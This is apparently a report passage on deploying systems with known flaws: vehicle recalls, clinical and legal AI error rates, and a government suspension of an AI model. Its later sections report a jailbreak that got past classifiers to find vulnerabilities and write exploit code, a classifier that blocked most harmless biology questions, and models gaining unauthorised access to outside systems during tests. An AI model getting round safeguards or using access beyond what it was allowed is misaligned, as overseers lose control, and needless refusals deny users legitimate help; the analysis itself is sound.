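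Twenty crashes among 2 million cars do not show whether the update worked. Judging that would require the miles driven on Autopilot and the number of comparable crashes, both before and after the update. A more obvious weakness is that the stricter setting is opt-in, because the drivers least willing to watch the road are probably the most likely to leave it off.

At the end of 2025, 20 months after opening the query, NHTSA had not announced whether the remedy was adequate. Tesla owners continued to use Autopilot throughout. Tesla later stopped using the name, which state officials considered misleading, in its California marketing, and so avoided a suspension of its licence to sell cars there.

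### What the law requires of a fix

US law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles that have a safety defect. In a 1975 case against GM, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures that result from foreseeable misuse by owners. The law therefore tolerates some failures, but a company can't always avoid a recall by blaming inattentive drivers.

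Once a manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. It must then repair the vehicles free of charge, replace them or refund the owners. If it chooses repair but does not fix a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the owner. NHTSA can also hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has met its duties and order it to do more. NHTSA usually opens a recall query first, and manufacturers often agree to a second recall before being ordered to carry one out. People can generally keep using the vehicles in the meantime.

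This law suits cars that customers own. Waymo, the robotaxi company that shares a parent with Google, owns its fleet, so it would be refunding itself. It can also update every car before it files a recall. In May 2025, for example, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars that might hit gates and chains, although it had finished updating them the previous December. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Recalls Over 1,200 Robotaxis Over Software Issue* (2025) quotes the company as saying it filed the recall "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". For a fleet like this, a recall mainly gives the regulator a record of the defect and a claimed repair to check.

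### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a September 2025 update that gave its cars a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The update thus added an error the old version had not made, as incompatible updates did in the laboratory game.

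Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September and updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, then decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

On 5 November, Waymo told Austin's public school district that updates were in place to solve the problem. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the district replied on 20 November that it had recorded five more violations since then, and that Waymo was averaging 1.5 a week. The district demanded, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

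Those five violations did not show that the fix had failed, since some cars did not get the update until 17 November. But the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. The cause of one violation, on 12 January, is partly known. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

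The update may have corrected the faulty predictions without preventing this violation, because a person had given the car the wrong answer. A company may count a defect as fixed once it has removed one cause, even though other causes can put a child getting on a bus in the same danger.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating its fleet. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

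The weekly rate of incidents may have fallen after the fix even if most incidents came after it, because that period was much longer. Schools were open for about 8 weeks from the first known case to the end of the rollout, and for roughly 35 weeks from then until the query. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 60 of them after the fix. The average would have fallen from 5 a week to 1.7. But if all 60 happened by mid-March, in about 14 school weeks, the rate in those weeks would have been 4.3 a week, hardly lower than before. In that case, the November update did little and something Waymo did later helped much more. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA treats the real total as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell which case is closer to the truth. A lack of citations also doesn't mean that no car passed a bus.

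Waymo responded more cautiously to other failures. In April 2026, an empty car drove onto a flooded road in Texas. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions the same day and later recalled 3,791 cars. In June, it recalled 3,871 after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove onto closed freeways with construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo had already stopped driving on freeways while it developed a fix. In both cases, Waymo limited its driving before it had a permanent fix, which is what the Austin school district had asked it to do.

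Austin's school district had little power to compel Waymo. Since 2017, Texas has barred local governments from regulating driverless cars, although a 2025 law lets the state suspend a company's authorisation. The district could issue $300 tickets, which would have totalled only $7,200 for all 24 violations. The recall query did not itself restrict where Waymo could operate, because states, not NHTSA, issue the permits for driverless services.

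Waymo kept expanding from the roughly 1,500 cars it had in July 2025. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that the 2,895 cars in the query make up nearly three quarters of the fleet, which implies a total of about 3,900. In August 2026, Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston, and it plans to expand to London, Munich and Singapore. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to a report that Waymo plans to run 20,000 cars. If each of those cars drove as much as Waymo's cars do now, the number of incidents would rise unless the rate per mile fell to less than a fifth of its current level.

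### How Waymo compares with human drivers

None of the known school-bus violations caused a collision, so they do not affect Waymo's crash statistics, which are very good. Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that auto insurers fund, covers fewer miles and uses a different method:

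| Who made the comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68% lower |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that federal rules require it to file. It estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and adjusts that rate for where in each city its cars drive most. It publishes its data so others can check the results, and earlier versions of the analysis passed peer review.

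Human drivers do not report every crash, which complicates comparisons with driverless cars. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so it raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles, against 0.67 for its own cars. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, rather than 82%.

The percentages also depend heavily on the human rate in each city. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate it uses varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but 71% below it in Phoenix, although its cars have slightly fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix. An error in a city's human rate could change the result there considerably.

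Critics also object that the average human driver is a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo's page compares its cars with the drivers now on the road. That is reasonable if its rides replace a typical mix of those drivers' trips, but less so if they mostly replace rides with sober professional drivers. The age of human drivers' cars seems to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

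For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of individual crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This avoids counting trivial bumps against Waymo but requires some guesswork. They needed Waymo's own mileage figures because companies do not have to disclose how far their driverless cars travel. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

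Waymo's advantage may be partly due to the roads its cars use. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both comparisons cover ordinary streets rather than freeways, in cities that get hardly any snow, so they provide little evidence of how Waymo's cars would do in other conditions.

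Waymo's figures cannot settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human fatal crash rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than human drivers'. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but even one death would increase the required distance. The evidence on serious injuries is stronger, since Waymo's figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

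### The cost of waiting

The RAND estimate the survey researchers discussed comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and her colleague David Groves. They compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios that varied how fast people adopted driverless cars, how fast the cars improved and how safe they eventually became. In all of them, cars 10% safer than human drivers were ready in 2020. Over the long term, waiting to deploy these cars never saved lives overall, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

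In this model, deploying driverless cars early prevents some deaths immediately, even if the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. Experience on real roads also helps developers make the cars safer. The advantage of early deployment is smaller in the first years, when few people use the cars and they are only slightly safer.

Both survey teams raised the main objection to early deployment, which is that early crashes could set adoption back. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year. If it allows driverless cars early, they drive 10% of all miles for ten years and are 50% safer on average, which saves 2,000 lives a year, or 20,000 in total. After that, whether or not the country started early, they drive half of all miles and are 90% safer, which saves 18,000 lives a year. A backlash to early crashes that delayed this second stage by just over 13 months would cancel the benefit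 of starting early. If the backlash would cause a five-year delay, early deployment saves more lives on average only when it raises the chance of that backlash by less than about 22 percentage points.

Cruise's history is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Its crash and concealment ended its own driverless service, but Waymo continued in the same city and grew. A worse crash, or one that involved several companies, could have different effects.

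RAND's comparison is also less relevant to Waymo than it was to the cars of 2017. If the safety figures are about right, Waymo is already close to or beyond the 75% threshold on the roads where it operates. Its harder decisions would then be about how to respond to particular failures, such as whether to stop driving in Austin when school buses are running.

A halt of this kind can also lead to injuries. Waymo's figures imply 2.73 fewer injury crashes per million miles in Austin than human drivers would have had. If its cars drove 100,000 miles a week during the hours the school district wanted to close to them, and human drivers would have replaced them for those miles, a halt would have led to about one extra injury crash every four weeks. It would also have prevented about six illegal passes in the same period, at the rate the district reported. None of the passes had hurt anyone, but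 a single collision with a child could have been far worse than a typical injury crash. Waymo could also have avoided streets with bus stops during those hours, which would probably have led to far fewer extra crashes than a full halt.

### Repeat failures, candour and expansion

Repeated failures did not stop Waymo from expanding. In July 2025, NHTSA closed an earlier investigation into Waymo without further action because the company had carried out two recalls. Asianet Newsable's *US Regulator Closes Probe Into Waymo Vehicles* (2025) reports that the problems investigated included cars entering construction zones. A year later, Waymo had to recall its fleet because cars were entering construction zones on freeways. The later failures may have had a different cause, but the investigation had not shown that the cars could handle construction zones in general.

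Waymo's good crash record and the demand for rides are more likely reasons for its growth than the school-bus fix. The company was expanding before the failure and continued while the fix's success was in doubt. The partial fix may have mattered mainly by giving regulators a reason not to intervene while they looked into whether it worked.

The clearest contrast with Cruise is a crash in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a remote Waymo worker called the emergency services and that the car stayed at the scene until the police arrived. Federal agencies investigated, but Waymo kept operating. This fits the view that regulators are more lenient towards a company that reports a crash openly, but the severity of the injuries could also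 explain the difference. The child had only minor injuries, whereas Cruise's car had dragged a badly hurt woman.

Three companies are too few, and too different, to show how much a fix changes deployment. Cruise depended on a parent company that was losing patience with the cost, Tesla's customers do the driving, and Waymo had a long safety record before its cars began passing school buses. Cruise also never returned its repaired cars to driverless service, so nobody knows how well its fix would have worked. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare many similar fleets, some with a fix and some without, and know how many miles each drove.

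## Clinical and legal software with known errors

Doctors and lawyers can usually check the output of their software before it harms anyone, whereas a driverless taxi has nobody on board to correct it. Many hospitals and law firms have therefore adopted software with known errors and relied on their staff to catch them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018, the electronic health records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's sepsis risk from their record and can alert staff when it is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

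The model did badly in several independent tests. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 test by Andrew Wong and colleagues in which the model flagged only 33% of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, so it raised about 240 false alarms for every 33 patients it correctly identified. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

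In a later study by Kamran and colleagues, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in earlier tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, partly because researchers defined sepsis in different ways.

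Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

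| Range across the four sites | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Patients flagged for each real case | 7–14 | 4–8 |

The new version was better at every site, but most of its alarms were still false. These figures also exclude patients who had already developed sepsis by the end of the first hour, because the scores are unreliable during that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching only about 42% of the total.

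All four health systems kept using version 1 for live alerts until they installed version 2 between August 2023 and November 2024, at least two years after the 2021 test. They then changed only which version triggered the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently first, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. At these sites, the fix reduced errors without increasing use, so it was very probably an improvement.

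Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested version 2 before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients in 198,494 encounters without showing doctors the scores. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. About 89% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues concluded that the false alarms might limit the model's usefulness unless hospitals chose thresholds carefully. Thresholds also do not transfer easily between hospitals. In the four-site study, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory Healthcare needed a threshold of 37 for the same result.

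Most users did not abandon version 1 quickly, even after its failures were published and a fix was released. In May 2025, Epic reported 125 organisations using version 1 and 78 using version 2. By August, 95 were using version 2, but more than 100 still had the original. These counts don't show how many hospitals had dropped the model earlier, but they suggest that failures reported in a medical journal deter hospitals from using a model much less than one might expect, even when the same vendor offers better software.

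Hospitals had other reasons to use the model. Sepsis guidelines strongly recommend screening patients, and hospitals commonly install prediction tools without testing them locally. Epic's model also works inside the records system its customers already have. Wong and colleagues note that several competing models have generally performed better, so accuracy alone does not explain its popularity. One before-and-after study of version 1 found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts, but Dutta and colleagues warn that staff may have begun to identify milder cases.

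It is unclear how often doctors catch the cases that version 2 misses. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a case, it would not appear in the study as a failure.

### AI-written clinical notes

An *AI scribe* listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record. Health systems use them mainly to reduce paperwork, so a busy clinic has a reason to adopt one even if the software's accuracy has not improved.

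*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found invented content and omissions at rates of 1.47% and 3.45%. They judged 44% of the invented content significant, meaning it could affect diagnosis or treatment. If a note has 20 sentences and errors are independent, about one note in eight would contain a significant invention. Errors probably cluster in difficult appointments, which would make the share of affected notes smaller.

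*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found omissions in the output of all six. But doctors' own notes are also incomplete. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that missing data is particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. The same study found that better instructions to the language model improved the AI-generated notes, although models given identical instructions still produced different results.

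Another partial fix is to give the scribe video as well as sound. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested this on simulated conversations about patients' medicines. The scribe still got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. It omitted only 10 of these and recorded the other 36 incorrectly, for example with the wrong drug or strength. It recorded one patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. A doctor who looks only for gaps in the note would miss this error, because the allergy field is filled in.

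Clinics have responded to the remaining errors mainly by setting conditions on how the software is used. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered a scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note before submitting it. The evidence came from their own checks of random notes, so it could not reveal errors they overlooked.

In a larger pilot, too, a claim of safety may rest on little checking. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and formally evaluated 356 of them for errors. If one note in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, the pilot would produce seven or eight such notes, but a random sample of 356 would have a 70% chance of containing none. The project also tracked how much of the notes physicians edited, but this is a poor measure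 of safety because a doctor can rewrite half a note and still leave a wrong dose in it.

Some errors would get past even a careful reviewer. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated appointments in which an interpreter made 20 errors. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of these into their notes. When the interpreter had mistranslated or left out something the patient said, one scribe repeated the error in 8 of 10 cases and the other in all 10. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language hears the same mistaken version, so the note will look correct to her. Someone who understands both languages would have to check the recording to catch the error.

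### Legal tools that look up their sources

In 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Legal publishers soon sold AI tools that they said solved this problem through *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a legal database for documents related to the lawyer's question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The model can take a case's name and details from these documents, so it needs to reconstruct them from training less often.

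LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. The questions covered general legal research, the law of particular places and times, simple facts about cases, and false premises that a good tool should correct. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no source for its main claims.

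| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

Without retrieval, OpenAI's GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three, so retrieval helped, but far less than the vendors had claimed. A low error rate can also be misleading, as the last column shows. Thomson Reuters' Practical Law tool hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, mostly because it gave so few complete answers.

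Retrieval leaves two main sources of error. The search may find the wrong documents, such as a similarly worded case from another state or one that has since been overruled. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it offered a real case, Luther v. Locke, which a different judge had decided. The model may also misread the right documents. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated the opposite of what a court had decided, or treated one side's argument as the court's ruling.

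These errors are harder to spot than invented cases. A lawyer can find out that a case doesn't exist by searching for its name, but she has to read a real case to see that the tool has misdescribed it. In some answers, Westlaw's tool relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw was suppressing citations to cases that its database marked as bad law. If so, this safeguard removed the citation that a lawyer would need to find the error.

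LexisNexis changed its promise when it released a second version of its tool after the test, saying "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Promising that links lead to real documents is much weaker than promising correct answers. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, but granted it after they published their first results.

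The study came too late to show whether retrieval persuaded firms to adopt AI, because at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms had begun to use some form of AI by January 2024. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research and offered their AI tools through platforms that lawyers already used, so convenience may have mattered as much as any claim about accuracy. One firm that assessed such products said that having to check their answers made any efficiency gain hard to measure.

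### Newer error rates

The 2024 figures describe old products. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three newer legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions and compared them with a group of lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products scored within four points of each other. A press release on Business Wire says that Alexi, one of the legal tools, was 80% accurate and the lawyers were 71% accurate. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were not included, so the benchmark cannot show how much Lexis or Westlaw had improved.

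General chatbots have not improved steadily at citing real cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The average document contained about 11 citations, which makes it possible to estimate how many documents would include at least one invented case if errors were independent:

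| Model | Invented citations | Documents with at least one, at 11 citations each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 53% |

Newer models also cite more cases per document than older ones, and the cases are less well known, so each takes longer to check. A lawyer can therefore have more work even when the error rate per citation is lower.

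Language models also tend to pick a court ruling when none of the options fits. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, showed six models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several rulings it cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 cases, he had removed the right ruling, so "none of these" was the correct answer. The models still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those cases.

### What courts and law firms did

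Courts have mostly set conditions on lawyers' use of AI. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of it. California now requires its courts to have policies on generative AI, and its state bar has proposed making lawyers verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing must vouch that its citations are not fabricated. None of these measures bans AI, but they make the person who files a document responsible for catching the AI's errors.

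Penalties have also become harsher. In August 2025, an Arizona judge sanctioned a lawyer after finding that 12 of the 19 cases in a brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", according to Cronkite News (2025). In early 2026, a lawyer in Oregon faced a reported $109,700 in sanctions and costs, and a federal appeals court imposed a $30,000 fine in another case. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes both as apparent records of their kind. In an Alabama case, the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

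The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions in the database that involve a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 as of 10 October, which is more than double the 2025 pace. Worldwide, the database had 2,203 cases by 19 October, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. Retrieval does not prevent this kind of error. In one October 2026 case, a person admitted to a federal court that they had taken legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

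Penalties may still have an effect despite these numbers. Lawyers now use AI much more, so the total could rise even if each filing had become less likely to contain an error. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at noticing invented cases. The database records only errors that a court discovered, so it omits those that lawyers corrected before filing and those that no one ever found.

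Still, mandatory review fails often enough in legal work to burden the courts. Lawyers have a stronger incentive to check than most doctors do, because a lawyer who files an invented case risks a fine and her career, while a wrong clinical note harms the patient more than the doctor. Yet lawyers have told courts they lacked the time to check. Many other filers represent themselves, do not know that AI can invent cases, and cannot afford a commercial legal database. Large firms have more resources, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that invented citations appeared in filings by prominent firms as recently as April 2026.

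Software can do some of the checking, but it is another partial fix. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but about 59% of the passages it flagged were correct. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 raised fewer false alarms but found only 63% of the errors. Both had trouble with page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

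Demir tried accepting one model's answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of test items for the strongest language model he tested. It also raised unnecessary human checks from 3.0% to 12.7% of items, so the method helps only if lawyers have time for roughly four times as many of them.

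## Language models released, withdrawn and released again

Each court, law firm or hospital decides whether to keep using a tool with known errors. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once, and a government can order it to do so. The US government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026. In the following months OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, held back one update and released others, and in all these cases someone had to decide what counted as a repair.

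### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block the main model when a request or answer looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards. None had found a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

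The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The company says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It had to infer what it needed to fix from a report that it believed had prompted the order.

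Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, developers could release almost nothing, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps.

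Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat these tests. The tests show only that these findings were harmless. The government may have worried about what a more determined attacker could achieve with the same bypass. Officials also had reason to doubt the earlier testing, because they learned of the bypass within three days of the release.

### A scale for jailbreaks

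The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had agreed how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's rating is based on the sum of its scores on the four criteria described earlier, such as how much it lets an attacker do beyond existing tools. Reviewers can raise the rating if they think the sum understates the danger, but can't lower it.

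A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would presumably get a 0 too. The government recalled a model over this finding, which would then merit no more than a note on this scale.

The scale compares a jailbroken model with the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

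That is sensible for a single flaw that defenders have had years to fix, but less reassuring for a general ability such as finding new flaws. Each time a competitor releases a model with that ability, a jailbreak that unlocks it in another model rates as less severe on the scale, even though attackers as a whole have become more dangerous. The marginal-risk argument in Anthropic's safety policy has the same weakness.

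### What the government accepted as a repair

Over about two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained the new classifier. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the researchers considered both versions "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model was available to the public again the next day.

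The version with fewer safeguards came back first, but only a small group of vetted organisations could use it. This suggests that the government cared about how widely the model was available at least as much as about how easily someone could get past a filter.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If the true figure were 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help investigate jailbreaks, although some customers dislike the data retention. These other layers matter more against a persistent attacker than raising the block rate by another fraction of a percentage point would.

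The company also committed to give government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic describes these commitments as partly existing practice and partly new proposals, so it is unclear whether the government required any of them. The company also opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

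The new classifier was probably not the main reason Fable 5 became acceptable. If the technique it blocked posed little risk, as Anthropic believed, blocking it removed almost none. Even if the government was right to fear the technique, blocking it was a weak fix, because Anthropic itself thinks complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Officials had also had two weeks to study the evidence, their own experts had tested the safeguards, and Anthropic had promised closer cooperation, any of which could have persuaded them.

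Politics may also have played a part. The order came ten days after a presidential executive order on AI security, and Anthropic had spent weeks working with officials on the approach behind it. There was no established procedure for recalling a model or releasing it again. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on clear technical grounds.

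By August Anthropic had disclosed a different kind of failure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. A filter on customers' requests could not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

### A filter that blocked too much on purpose

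Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic judged that it could significantly help someone who wanted to make a biological weapon.

Harmful and harmless biology are hard to tell apart. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Using one that also blocked harmless biology questions meant it could release the model earlier to people who had no questions about biology.

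The company then rewrote the rules it uses to train the classifier, with advice from internal and external experts. On 7 August it released a new version, which sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model in the company's own tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms. It still would not answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

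Anthropic reversed the usual order of a partial fix. It started with a safeguard that made many harmless mistakes and few dangerous ones, then widened access as the safeguard became more precise. A hospital could do the same by letting a new dosing tool advise only on the safest drugs at first.

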